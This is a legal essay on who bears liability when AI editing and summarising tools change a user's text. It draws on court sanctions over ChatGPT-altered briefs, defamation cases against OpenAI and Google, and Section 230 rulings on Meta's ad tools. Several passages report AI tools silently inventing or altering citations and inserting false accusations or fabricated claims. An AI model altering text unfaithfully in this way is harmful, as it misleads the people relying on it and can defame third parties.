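Lawyers who sign court papers are usually responsible for the text even if they can prove that a tool changed it. On 31 July 2026, the Connecticut Supreme Court sanctioned Ian Gottlieb and his firm, GLG Law, over errors that ChatGPT had introduced into filings in landlord-tenant cases.

In Kosel Equity's *Memorandum* (2026), filed for the landlord in response to the court's questions, the firm described how it had prepared one brief. The lawyers did research in the legal database Lexis and wrote a first draft, then used ChatGPT to organise and format the brief, remove repeated arguments and keep it within the word limit. According to the memorandum, nobody noticed before filing that the AI had "intuitively made changes to the brief".

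The firm filed the brief on 9 January. Gottlieb learned of the errors on the evening of 10 February, when he read an opposing brief from several legal aid organisations. Students at Yale Law School had worked on the opposing brief. He contacted the court's chief clerk the next day. Government Technology reported that one phrase Gottlieb's firm had presented as a quotation did not appear in the case it cited.

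At a hearing in July, Gottlieb said he had done his own research and checked his citations before pasting the drafts into ChatGPT. The court found that the program had then added citations or altered existing ones without his knowledge, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT вигадав судові рішення, а адвокат подав їх до суду* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the *Hartford Courant*'s report. The result was inaccurate and misleading. Law360's *Connecticut Pulse* counted seven errors and reported that the court attributed them to negligence in using a new technology, not to intent.

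The penalty was mild. Gottlieb must complete six hours of legal education, half of it on generative AI, and he and the firm must each donate $1,000 to a professional organisation that trains lawyers in the subject. According to InternetUA's translation of its remarks, the court called the decision a reminder that lawyers remain personally responsible for the truth and accuracy of whatever they file.

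On Gottlieb's account, this was a failure of fidelity by the tool. A request to shorten and organise a brief allows a tool to cut and move sentences, but not to replace one authority with another. However, the court was enforcing Gottlieb's duty to it, and it did not have to decide whether OpenAI, the vendor of ChatGPT, owed him anything. Gottlieb also checked the brief too early, verifying the draft before the last edit rather than the version he filed.

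### New rules for court filings

Connecticut's trial courts adopted a rule on generative AI, Practice Book section 4-9, in June 2026, while the Supreme Court was still considering the case. *Artificial Intelligence and Connecticut Family Law in 2026* (Shattuck, Nelson and Nemiroff, 2026) quotes the rule as applying to anyone who uses generative AI in "the creation or editing" of a court document. They must independently verify any citations, legal authorities or evidence that the AI produced. By filing the document, they also represent that they have made good-faith, diligent efforts to comply.

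Without the word "editing", a lawyer in Gottlieb's position might argue that he had created the brief himself and only tidied it with AI. But the rule requires verification only of what the AI "produced", and someone who doesn't know that a tool has replaced a citation won't know there is anything to verify. The safe course is to check every citation in the final version.

The rule also applies to people without lawyers, according to *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, from Mealey's. Signing a document now certifies compliance with the rule, and neither the court nor its clerk has to look for errors. Sanctions can include a nonsuit or a default judgment, either of which would make the filer lose the case. That could be harsh on a tenant who uses an AI tool to improve the English in an eviction defence, or on a client who did not know that the lawyer was using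 one.

Connecticut's appellate courts published their own rules in July, effective immediately. The rules give the courts more ways to sanction filers, as reported in Law360's *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers On Hook For AI Errors*.

Other courts have made similar choices. New York's statewide rule, in force since June 2026, lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but makes them responsible for checking the result (LexBlog). Florida's Supreme Court issued a rule in response to fabricated material in filings (Rabb, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*). The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut relies on an older rule governing signatures. Its *Notice to Counsel and Litigants Regarding AI-Assisted Research* (2025) warns of a "no-tolerance policy" for briefs containing invented legal propositions or severe misstatements of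 the law, whether or not AI was used.

### A brief "enhanced" by AI

California's Court of Appeal dealt with a more careless lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), an employment case. He said he had written the first drafts of his briefs, used ChatGPT to enhance the writing, and run the results through other AI programs to look for errors. He had not read the final text before filing it. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. Many of the cases existed but did not contain the quoted words, and a few did not exist.

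The court fined him $10,000 and told him to give his client a copy of the opinion. It held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whatever its source. Having one AI program check another's output did not satisfy this duty. The lawyer said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent citations, but the court replied that the problem had been widely publicized.

The court refused the other side's request for legal fees, partly because that side's lawyers had not reported the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only when the court raised the issue. Those lawyers had every reason to look for weaknesses in the brief. Their apparent failure to notice the fabrications shows how hard such errors can be to see in fluent text, though it does not excuse a lawyer who never read his own brief.

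### Police reports and the first draft

California imposes a more specific duty on police officers. Some departments use programs such as Axon's Draft One, which turns an officer's body camera audio into a written report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One was designed not to keep its drafts. A defence lawyer who questioned a sentence in the final report might therefore be unable to find out whether the officer or the software wrote it.

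Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police departments to have a policy for such reports. If an officer writes an official report wholly or partly with AI, it must:

- identify each AI program that the officer used
- disclose prominently that AI wrote all or part of it
- carry the officer's signature, verifying that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

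The department must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the program and any audio or video it worked from. An unsigned AI draft does not count as the officer's statement. California thus treats the officer as adopting the report by signing it, much as a ghostwriter's client adopts a book by approving it.

With these records, a lawyer can compare the recording, the draft and the signed report. If a suspect on the video denied hitting someone and the report contains an admission, the lawyer can see whether the software or the officer introduced the change. The law works less well when an officer types an account and asks an AI program to polish it. The "first draft" that the department must keep is the AI's version, so the source text, the officer's own wording, may disappear. It is also unclear whether a report counts as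 partly AI-generated if the program only corrected a few commas.

### Is it fair to make the user check?

There are good reasons to put the risk on users. They know what they meant, they chose the tool, and they can usually read the output before anyone else. The judge or buyer who receives the text has none of these advantages. In *Ayer*, Emery relied on the dealer's choice to send the message by telegraph, although the dealer could not see it as it arrived in Philadelphia. A user who can see the output has a weaker excuse than the dealer had.

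Experiments by Röttger and colleagues showed that many users leave AI text as it is even when asked to check it. Expertise can make people less careful. According to Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'*, David Stich, a Connecticut lawyer who filed non-existent citations, said he trusted the tool because it had also cited several cases he recognised from 35 years of practice. A brief that a lawyer wrote and checked the day before is likely to look just as familiar, even if a tool has since changed it.

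A duty to check is more workable when the user has a better method than rereading. Software that compares two documents can list every difference between them in seconds, which makes it an inexpensive successor to the telegraph company's repeated message. It would have shown Gottlieb each altered citation, and it would show the roofer's customer that "not" had become "now". It helps less after a heavy rewrite, because almost every line is different. A lawyer can still look up every citation again, but someone who has had a long personal letter rewritten has no similar way to check it.

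It is reasonable to expect this of lawyers and police officers, who have training and professional duties, and whose mistakes can cause other people to lose their homes or their liberty. The case for being as strict is weaker with a tenant fighting an eviction without a lawyer, or with anyone who uses a tool because they struggle to write English. Courts can consider this when choosing a sanction, and a correction or a second chance to file would often be enough.

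Even if the user is answerable to the recipient, it is also unclear whether the user or the vendor should ultimately bear the loss. The lumber dealer in *Ayer* had to honour the wrong price, but he recovered his $80 from the company that caused the error. A user today would first have to overcome the vendor's disclaimers. *Primrose* offers the vendor only partial support, because the court relied on the message being in code. A vendor whose tool edits a plain English sentence such as "I can sell you the lathe for $1,500" can easily foresee that changing the number might cost someone money.

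## Who is liable in defamation when the tool supplied the false words?

Liability usually falls on the user who posted the words, and sometimes on nobody. A customer who posts version C under their own name has published an accusation against the roofer, even if the tool wrote it. But in the United States the roofer must also prove fault, which is difficult if the customer did not notice the accusation and the tool's vendor had never heard of the roofer. The leading rulings on machine-made statements concern chatbots and search engines, so they only partly settle who is liable when a tool rewrites a user's text.

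### What the injured person has to prove

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court set out the usual elements of a defamation claim. The statement must be defamatory, refer to the claimant and reach someone else who would understand its damaging meaning, and the claimant must suffer injury. A statement is defamatory if it harms a person's reputation. California's libel statute, for example, covers words that expose someone to "hatred, contempt, ridicule, or obloquy" or tend to injure them in their occupation, and Version C easily qualifies as defamatory.

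The statement must also be false, and in the United States the claimant has to prove fault. Private people generally need to prove only negligence, which Tennessee's courts describe as a failure to take care in finding out the truth. Public figures must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or published it despite serious doubts about its truth; it does not refer to spite. A local roofer is almost certainly a private person, while a state governor is not.

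English law does not require fault, so even a careful and honest publisher can be liable. A publisher who relies on truth as a defence must prove that the statement was true. The claimant must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. In German law, whether fault is required depends on the remedy. A court can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding fault, but damages normally require it.

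### Masson and the altered quotations

The main American authority on changing someone's words is the Supreme Court's decision in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson was a psychoanalyst who lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after turning against Freud's theories. The journalist Janet Malcolm taped more than 40 hours of interviews with him and wrote a long article for *The New Yorker*, much of it in his own words. One reviewer of the book version thought those words revealed a "grandiose egotist".

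Masson sued for libel, claiming that Malcolm had invented or distorted some of the quotations. The Supreme Court considered six passages. None appeared on the tapes in the form Malcolm had printed, although she said she had also taken notes of unrecorded conversations.

| Printed version | What the tapes contained | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior analysts saw him as an "intellectual gigolo" | He was "much too junior" for them to be seen with | Yes |
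| He would have made Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun" | He called its library priceless, and separately talked of having great parties there | Yes, but this was a closer question |
| He changed his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |
| He did not know why he had called psychoanalysis sterile in a lecture | He said it because he believed it | Yes |
| Analysts would call him the greatest analyst after Freud | He said that no other analyst shared his position | Yes |
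| He refused to stay silent when told it was "the honorable thing to do" | The same plea also offered him a chance to save face and perhaps get his job back | Yes |

Malcolm made the last change by cutting words. A summarising tool could do the same kind of damage without inventing anything.

A deliberate alteration counts as knowing falsity only if it produces "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". The Court rejected Masson's argument that any deliberate change beyond grammar and syntax should count, because reporters have to tidy rambling speech and often work from notes. It also saw no workable way to separate tidying from other changes except by what a reasonable reader would understand.

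The Court also rejected the appeals court's looser standard, which protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what Masson said. But readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's words, not the writer's interpretation. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had reached a similar result in 1980, after a television commentator misquoted the novelist Heinrich Böll. It held that anyone who quotes an ambiguous remark according to their own interpretation must make that clear.

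Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, objected to requiring a material change. The Court had to assume that Malcolm had attributed words to Masson knowing that he had not said them. White thought this was plainly a knowing falsehood, and complained that under the majority's rule "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". In his view, a jury could then decide whether the misquotation was damaging enough to be libel.

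White's approach is simpler for a journalist with a tape recorder, who can leave out the quotation marks when unsure. It would suit editing tools poorly, because their users ask for new wording. The majority's test permits version A but not version B.

The Court sent the case back, and two trials followed. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* records that the second jury found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find that Malcolm had written them recklessly, so Masson lost despite being misquoted.

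### Why version B is not libel

Version B makes a material change, but a false quotation is libel only if it also harms the speaker's reputation. In *Masson*, the Court described two ways this could happen. The quotation could attribute a damaging fact to the speaker, such as a criminal conviction, or it could make the speaker look arrogant, cruel or dishonest merely for having said the words. Quoting a customer as saying that a roofer fixed a leak does neither.

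White gave an example of a libel claim that would fail for this reason. If Malcolm had written that Masson said he wore contact lenses, when he had said nothing about his eyes, a judge should dismiss the case even though she had made up the quotation. Libel law compensates people for damage to their reputation, and a person can be misquoted without suffering any. It doesn't cover the customer's losses from version B, such as a weaker position in a dispute over the bill.

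Other reversals could be defamatory. The leader of an anti-abortion group, for example, might lose the respect of its members if a tool retagged one of the leader's posts #ProChoice. American courts generally accept that a statement can be defamatory if it lowers someone's standing with a substantial and respectable group, even if other people would admire that person for it.

Publication is a further obstacle to a claim against the vendor. Malcolm's article went to the magazine's readers, but an editing tool normally shows its output only to the person it misrepresents, which is not publication. If the user then posts the text, the vendor can argue that the user published it. Masson claimed that he had asked to see his quotations before they appeared and that the magazine had brushed him off, whereas the user of an "improve my post" button can usually see the new text before posting it.

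A platform that publishes the altered text itself, as X does with its translations, is closer to Malcolm's position. A notice that a post is a translation would warn readers not to rely on the exact wording, but it would hardly prepare them for the opposite meaning. A private person could then try to prove that the platform was negligent. A politician would have to prove that the platform knew the words were false or seriously doubted their truth, which is difficult if no employee looked at the sentence.

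When someone else publishes the altered text, an English claim for false attribution or a German claim based on the right of personality may suit the user better than a libel claim.

### How version C reaches the neighbour

In version C, the injured party is the roofer. The case against the vendor differs at each of the three stages the words pass through.

**The tool returns version C to the customer.** This counts as publication, because one reader other than the roofer is enough. But the customer knows what happened and asked only for better wording. A reasonable person in that position would take the sentence for a bad draft. If the customer deletes it, the roofer's reputation has not suffered.

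**The customer posts it.** The customer has adopted the accusation and published it to strangers. It is no defence that a machine wrote it, because someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who made it up. Courts do overlook small errors if the "gist" or "sting" of a statement is true, so the customer might argue that version C is close enough to the truth, since the leak is still there. But the sting of version C is that the roofer was dishonest, while the source text complained only of lateness and incomplete work. The argument would be stronger if the customer had paid in full and the roofer had refused to come back.

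A neighbour reads the review and hires a different roofer. Readers see only the customer's name and the final wording. Section 230 will usually prevent the roofer from suing the review site, but the vendor's responsibility is less certain. At common law, people who supply a defamatory statement can be liable when others repeat it, if they should have expected the repetition. A vendor that puts a button marked "improve my review" next to a box marked "post" should expect people to post the result. The roofer would still have to prove that the vendor was at fault.

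### When neither the customer nor the vendor is at fault

Suppose the customer did not notice the accusation, and nobody at the vendor knew the tool had added it. The roofer has lost work over a false statement, yet each defendant can argue it did nothing wrong.

The customer's excuse is weak for version C because almost every word of the original has gone and the new sentence takes only a few seconds to read. Röttger and colleagues found that many users leave AI text unchanged, but a common habit can still be careless. A jury could reasonably expect someone to read an accusation of dishonesty before publishing it. The excuse is stronger if the customer reads no English, relied on the tool for a translation, and had no reason to distrust it.

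The roofer would argue that the vendor designed the tool badly, because the vendor could foresee the problem from published research and had an easy way to check for it. Checking a chatbot's answers about the roofer would require knowing the facts, but software can compare an editing tool's output with the source text and check whether it adds an accusation, without any information about the roof.

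This is probably the roofer's best argument, but it would be expensive to prove. The roofer would need evidence of what a careful vendor does, how well such checks work and whether one would have caught version C. Goldman warns in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that references to industry standards in such cases raise costly factual questions, starting with what the industry is. Calling the claim product liability instead of defamation might not help, because American courts are wary of claimants who relabel an injury to reputation to avoid defamation law's limits.

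If version C had been about a governor, the gap would be wider still, because the governor would have to prove actual malice. A user who never read the accusation had no doubts about it, and carelessness does not amount to actual malice. The vendor didn't know about the accusation either, so both could escape liability for a serious and obvious falsehood.

English law avoids this gap by making the customer liable even if they were not at fault, provided the review caused serious harm. In Germany, the roofer could at least get a court order barring the customer from repeating the accusation. These rules protect the roofer better, but they burden the user for what may have been the tool's error.

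### Google's search suggestions

In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on an early form of machine-made statement, Google's autocomplete suggestions. A businessman and his company had found that when people typed his name, Google suggested adding "Scientology" or the German word for "fraud". The lower courts saw no defamatory statement, but the Federal Court disagreed because users would assume some real connection between the man and the words.

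The court treated the suggestions as Google's own content because Google's program had formed the combinations from earlier searches. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but it became responsible once it knew that a particular suggestion violated someone's rights. The court sent the case back for a decision on that basis.

The idea that a company is responsible for what its program composes could apply to a rewriting tool. But the ruling requires prior notice, which would make it much less useful to the roofer, who is unlikely to learn of version C until the customer has posted it. Autocomplete also offered the same words to anyone who searched for the name, whereas an editing tool may produce a sentence only once, for one customer.

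### Munich and the AI Overviews

Munich's regional court went further in May 2026, in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishing companies complained about summaries shown in January to people who searched for one of the companies' names with the German word for "scam". One summary began by confirming that the company was known for dubious business practices, then described subscription traps and unjustified bills and advised readers on what to do.

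The summary associated the publishers with other companies, but none of the linked pages made that connection. The first source Google listed did not mention the publishers.

The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It held that the summaries were Google's own statements. They answered the search with their own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims found in none of the sources. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could compare a summary with its source pages.

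Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a publisher is still responsible for a mistake even if readers could have discovered it. German courts take the same view of newspaper headlines, which many people read without turning to the article. The judges added that a summary would be of little use if people had to check every link.

The publishers could not have sued the linked websites for claims those sites never made. If Google had been responsible only for obvious violations after a complaint, the publishers might have had no effective remedy. The court therefore denied Google the protection that EU law gives companies that merely host other people's content.

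Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of AI Overviews in a trademark case, LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume company had objected to AI-generated texts about cheaper imitations of its scents. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, explains that the judges did not treat the texts as Google's own advertising. The texts largely reflected the search results, and each statement had a supporting link.

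The courts applied different laws, so their rulings do not necessarily conflict. Together, the rulings suggest that a company is more likely to be treated as an intermediary if its tool stays close to the sources. That gives vendors a reason to make their tools faithful even without a legal duty of fidelity.

The Munich ruling is not final. A court of first instance issued it in proceedings for a temporary order, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

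Parts of the reasoning in LG München I fit version C well. The accusation about the money is absent from the source text, and comparing two sentences is easier than comparing a summary with several websites. But Google itself displayed the summaries to the public, whereas the customer posts version C under their own name, so a neighbour would see it as the customer's statement. The roofer can also sue the customer, so protecting the roofer depends less on holding the vendor directly responsible. The ruling is therefore a stronger precedent against Instagram's headlines than against an editing tool whose user reviews the result.

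### Walters and the journalist who did not believe it

The American case of *Walters v. OpenAI* began when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that, after several failed attempts, the program produced a fictitious account in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the real complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes his claim as apparently the first to allege that a chatbot had produced defamatory content.

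A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025, for three independent reasons. First, it found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be wrong, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), and he admitted that he had not believed the accusation. Second, the court found that Walters had failed to prove fault, whether negligence or actual malice. Third, it found that he had no damages to recover.

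Goldman reads the decision as rejecting automatic liability for everything a company's model makes up. He also thinks the judge implied that taking steps against such errors rules out actual malice altogether. As a general rule, that would be too generous to vendors, because a company could take sensible precautions and still ignore a falsehood that someone had reported.

The ruling would help a vendor when its tool returns version C to the customer. Like Riehl, the customer has good reason to know that the accusation is false, and may have seen the vendor's warnings. The ruling would help much less once the review is online, because the neighbour has not seen the warnings, does not know what the customer originally typed, and has no reason to disbelieve the accusation. Riehl did not publish the false summary, so the Georgia court did not have to consider readers like the neighbour. The ruling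 also came from a trial court, so it does not bind courts elsewhere.

### Starbuck and the repeated accusations

In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court allowed a similar claim against Google to go ahead. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, alleges that Google's AI tools produced false statements that he had committed crimes, including sexual assault and shooting a man, and had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. His complaint lists 22 statements from August to October 2025. He says he had been complaining about earlier falsehoods since 2023 and had written to Google's legal department twice before the first of these statements appeared.

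Google asked Judge Adams to dismiss the case at the outset. It argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, that its warnings prevented readers from relying on the statements, and that he had not alleged facts amounting to actual malice. She rejected all three arguments on 24 July.

Her ruling is more limited than that outcome suggests. At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the claimant's factual allegations and considers only whether he could conceivably win. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion of the case with the law professor Eugene Volokh, calls the state's rules unusually permissive. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI had sent falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from the AI itself. Google objected that he could hardly accuse the program of habitually producing falsehoods and then rely on its output, but Adams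 would not reject the figure before the parties had exchanged evidence.

Google had also agreed to assume, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that point. She also did not consider the effect of Google's warnings, because she had no evidence of their wording or who saw them. She distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia judge had ruled after the parties had gathered evidence. She also noted that Delaware does not require proof that the recipient believed the accusation, whereas Georgia does on Google's reading of *Walters*.

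That last point matters most for an editing tool. A Delaware court might not dismiss the roofer's claim merely because the customer knew that version C was untrue. But the facts of *Starbuck* are otherwise quite different, since Starbuck complains of repeated accusations in answer to questions about him. The case does not establish that a vendor is liable when it returns one false sentence to the person who asked for an edit.

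### Would it help to warn the vendor?

Notice matters in most of these cases. The Federal Court of Justice required it for autocomplete. The Munich judges considered requiring it for AI Overviews, but did not need to decide because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. For Starbuck, the letters are evidence of actual malice, since a company has little excuse for continuing to publish a statement it knows is false. He will still have to prove that the people responsible for the output knew it was false, which may be difficult because the letters went to the lawyers of a large company.

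Notice is less useful against an editing tool. By the time the roofer complains, version C is on a review site that the vendor may not control. The vendor could block further accusations against that roofer, but this would not protect the next business a customer writes about, such as a dentist. A complaint is more useful when the company also displays the text, as X does with translations, because the company can remove the false version.

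Many complaints about the same kind of error could help prove negligence. If a vendor knows that its tool often turns delays into accusations of theft, it should probably fix the tool or withdraw the feature. That knowledge would not normally prove actual malice, because knowing that a tool makes mistakes is different from knowing that a particular statement is false. Walters argued that OpenAI knew its model could invent facts, but the Georgia court did not think that was enough.

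The roofer will usually do better to contact the customer, who can compare version C with the source text and correct the review at once. Refusing could count against the customer, since American courts sometimes treat a refusal to retract as evidence of actual malice. In England, a publisher who did not know that the statement was false can make a formal offer of amends, which includes a correction, an apology and compensation.

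A customer who pays damages to the roofer may want to recover the money from the vendor. A defamation claim would not work, because the customer's loss is the damages they paid rather than harm to their own reputation. The customer would need a claim in contract or negligence, or a right to make the vendor share the damages if the vendor was also liable to the roofer.

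## Does Section 230 protect a tool that rewrites its user's text?

Section 230 protects a vendor from liability for what the user wrote, but probably not for unlawful content that the tool added. If the customer typed a lie about the roofer and the tool only corrected the spelling, the roofer could sue the customer but not the vendor. If the tool added the accusation in version C, the vendor would probably have to rely on other defences, such as a lack of fault. The closest rulings on AI tools come from trial courts and concern advertisements, so how Section 230 applies to writing assistants is still open to argument.

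### Whose words are they?

Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". An interactive computer service can be a website or almost any other online software. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because partial responsibility is enough, a user and a company can both be content providers for the same sentence, in which case Section 230 does not protect the company from liability for that sentence.

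Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for a defamatory message on one of its boards. Prodigy had deleted some offensive messages, and the court reasoned that this made it the publisher of those it left up. A competitor, CompuServe, had escaped liability in a similar case because it had no chance to review what it carried. A service that moderated its boards therefore risked more liability than one that did not. Congress wanted services to be able to remove or edit some posts without becoming liable for the rest.

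Section 230 also covers providers of software that can "digest" or "translate" content, which helps vendors of summarising and translation tools. But a vendor still has to show that the information came from someone else. If a tool mistranslates a customer's words into an accusation that a roofer committed theft, the accusation did not come from the customer. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond digesting content and are not protected, although the Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230. Autocorrect that runs entirely on a phone may not qualify, because a covered service must give multiple users access to a server.

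### From small corrections to a deleted "not"

In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the editor of an email newsletter about museum security received a message claiming that a woman named Batzel owned art stolen by a Nazi ancestor. He made minor changes and sent it to his subscribers, and Batzel sued him for libel. The Ninth Circuit held that his changes were not "development", because publishers normally edit material "while retaining its basic form and message".

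That phrase is close to a fidelity standard. The court also required that a reasonable person in the editor's position would have thought the writer meant the message for publication online, and it sent the case back on that point. A tool that posted a customer's private notes as a review could lose protection under this condition, even if it reproduced them accurately.

The test courts now use comes from the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Roommates.com matched people with spare rooms to people looking for rooms. It made every subscriber state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and choose from menus what they would accept in a roommate. Two housing groups sued, arguing that this was unlawful discrimination.

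Chief Judge Kozinski held that a website counts as a developer, and so loses Section 230 protection, when it contributes materially to what allegedly makes the content unlawful. The site had no protection for its compulsory questions, the profiles built from the answers, or a search system that used those answers to hide listings. It was protected for the comments subscribers wrote in an optional free-text box, because it published them as written and had not asked for anything discriminatory.

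Kozinski gave two examples of how the test applies to editing. A website operator who corrects spelling, removes obscenities or trims a post for length keeps its protection if the edits have nothing to do with what makes the post unlawful. An operator who deletes the word "not" from a message saying someone "did not steal the artwork" loses its protection, because the deletion turns an innocent message into a libel.

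Judge McKeown, writing for three dissenters, thought the majority had left websites with "no bright lines". She feared companies would give up useful ways of sorting and searching what people post. The majority tried to limit that risk by telling courts to decide close cases in favour of protection.

### The roofer review under this test

The result depends on what the customer typed as well as on what the tool returned.

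| What the customer typed | What the tool returned | Does the vendor have protection if the roofer sues? |
|---|---|---|
| The original complaint | Version A | Yes, since the customer supplied every claim |
| The original complaint | Version C | Probably not, since the tool added the accusation |
| Version C, misspelled | Version C, spelled correctly | Yes, since the customer supplied the accusation |
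| Version C | A milder but still damaging accusation | Probably, since the tool reduced the harm |

A tool that softens a customer's accusation is unfaithful to the customer, but the vendor probably keeps its Section 230 protection. A tool can change a user's meaning considerably without making the text more unlawful, so a material change is not necessarily a material contribution.

Version B closely resembles Kozinski's example of the deleted "not", except that it turns a complaint into praise, so the roofer has no reason to sue. A neighbour who hired the roofer because of the review might have one. Section 230 would probably not defeat the neighbour's claim, because the vendor could hardly attribute the word "now" to the customer. The neighbour would still have to show that the vendor owed a duty to someone who happened to read a public review.

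The customer's choice to post version C doesn't turn the tool's accusation into something the customer provided, though a vendor might argue that its tool only suggested the text. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument from the roommate site, that each subscriber took the last step before a profile appeared. Kozinski answered that a projectionist may press the last button before a film starts, but is not its sole producer. The customer's decision to post can still matter to liability in defamation.

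The vendor has a better argument from the wording of the "not" example, though a court would probably treat that wording as part of the illustration and not as a requirement. Kozinski described an operator who deletes that word "in order to" make the message libellous, and a language model that adds an accusation has no such aim. If protection depended on intention, vendors would keep it for nearly every accidental change. But the statutory definition is based on responsibility for creating or developing the information, and the main test is based on contribution. Neither mentions intention.

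Section 230 also protects users. In 2006, California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's article in online newsgroups. The customer could make the unusual argument that the accusation in version C also came from someone else, the vendor. A court might well reply that the customer helped to develop the text by asking for it. If the customer's argument succeeded and the vendor was not at fault, the roofer would have no one to hold liable.

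### Meta's advertising tools

The first important AI case was *Forrest v. Meta* (2024). Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, found that scammers were using his name and likeness in Facebook advertisements for fraudulent investments. He alleged that Meta's software combined the scammers' images, text and audio, and used generative AI to create versions of the advertisements that more people would respond to. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case because it was unclear whether Meta's tools were neutral or had contributed to what made the advertisements unlawful.

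In *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, Goldman criticises the judge for accepting vague allegations about how the tools worked. He also objects that courts have used the phrase "neutral tools" since the *Roommates.com* decision without ever defining it. This objection is serious for writing assistants because an "improve" button is neutral in the sense that anyone can use it on any text, but its output may contain a claim the user didn't write.

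Another judge in the same district, Richard Seeborg, decided two similar cases on 24 March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims of a fraud had clicked on advertisements for investment groups on Facebook and Instagram. In WhatsApp groups, the scammers then persuaded them to buy shares in a Chinese education company, which became almost worthless. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* reproduces much of the ruling, including its account of three tools that the scammers allegedly used:

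- Flexible Format chose the images, layout and placement that Meta predicted would work best.
- Dynamic Creative mixed and matched the advertiser's images, text and audio.
- Advantage+ Creative used generative AI to produce new text and images.

Seeborg relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool also wrote its own advertisements, including one promising a steady weekly income to people tired of living from one pay cheque to the next. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written this without the scammers' "inspiration", but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta". He let claims for negligence and for aiding and abetting fraud continue.

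The journalist's request already contained an implausible promise, which the tool elaborated. The roofer's customer had not accused anyone of dishonesty, so the case for withholding protection is stronger for version C than it was in *Bouck*. However, the experiment showed what Meta's tool could do, but it didn't show what the tool had done for these scammers. Seeborg had to assume the victims' allegations were true, and no one had yet proved which words the tool wrote.

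In *Suddeth v. Meta*, Seeborg reached the opposite result. The scam was similar, but the plaintiffs were financial professionals whom the scammers had impersonated (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*). The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that its tools had helped write them. Seeborg held that the scammers alone had chosen to use the false endorsements, and that Meta's means of distributing them were neutral.

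The two rulings sensibly distinguish spreading a statement from composing it. They also show how much can depend on how a lawyer drafts a complaint. *Suddeth* did not establish that Meta's AI had played no part in those advertisements. Tushnet, in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, notes how easily the victims in *Bouck* overcame the defence, and thinks the ruling should worry company boards.

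The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that a generative tool should count as neutral because it works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest. This is persuasive for a tool that only rearranges an advertiser's words, but less so for one that adds a false claim. Protection under Section 230 depends on who created the information, and treating every advertiser alike does not change who created it.

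They also warn that calling Meta the "creator" could expose it to direct claims for false advertising, which don't require proof of intent. Seeborg could have avoided that problem by holding only that Meta might have contributed materially. *Bouck* does not bind other judges on either point.

### A lost defence is not a lost case

On 11 June 2026, less than three months after the victims in *Bouck* gained their advantage, Seeborg dismissed their suit under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act. This 1998 statute bars many class actions under state law over false statements connected with buying shares. Goldman explains in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the argument that had overcome Section 230 also defeated the claim. If Meta had helped to write the false statements, the suit was about false statements that led people to buy shares, which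 the 1998 statute covers. In July, another judge in the district applied the same reasoning to two related cases.

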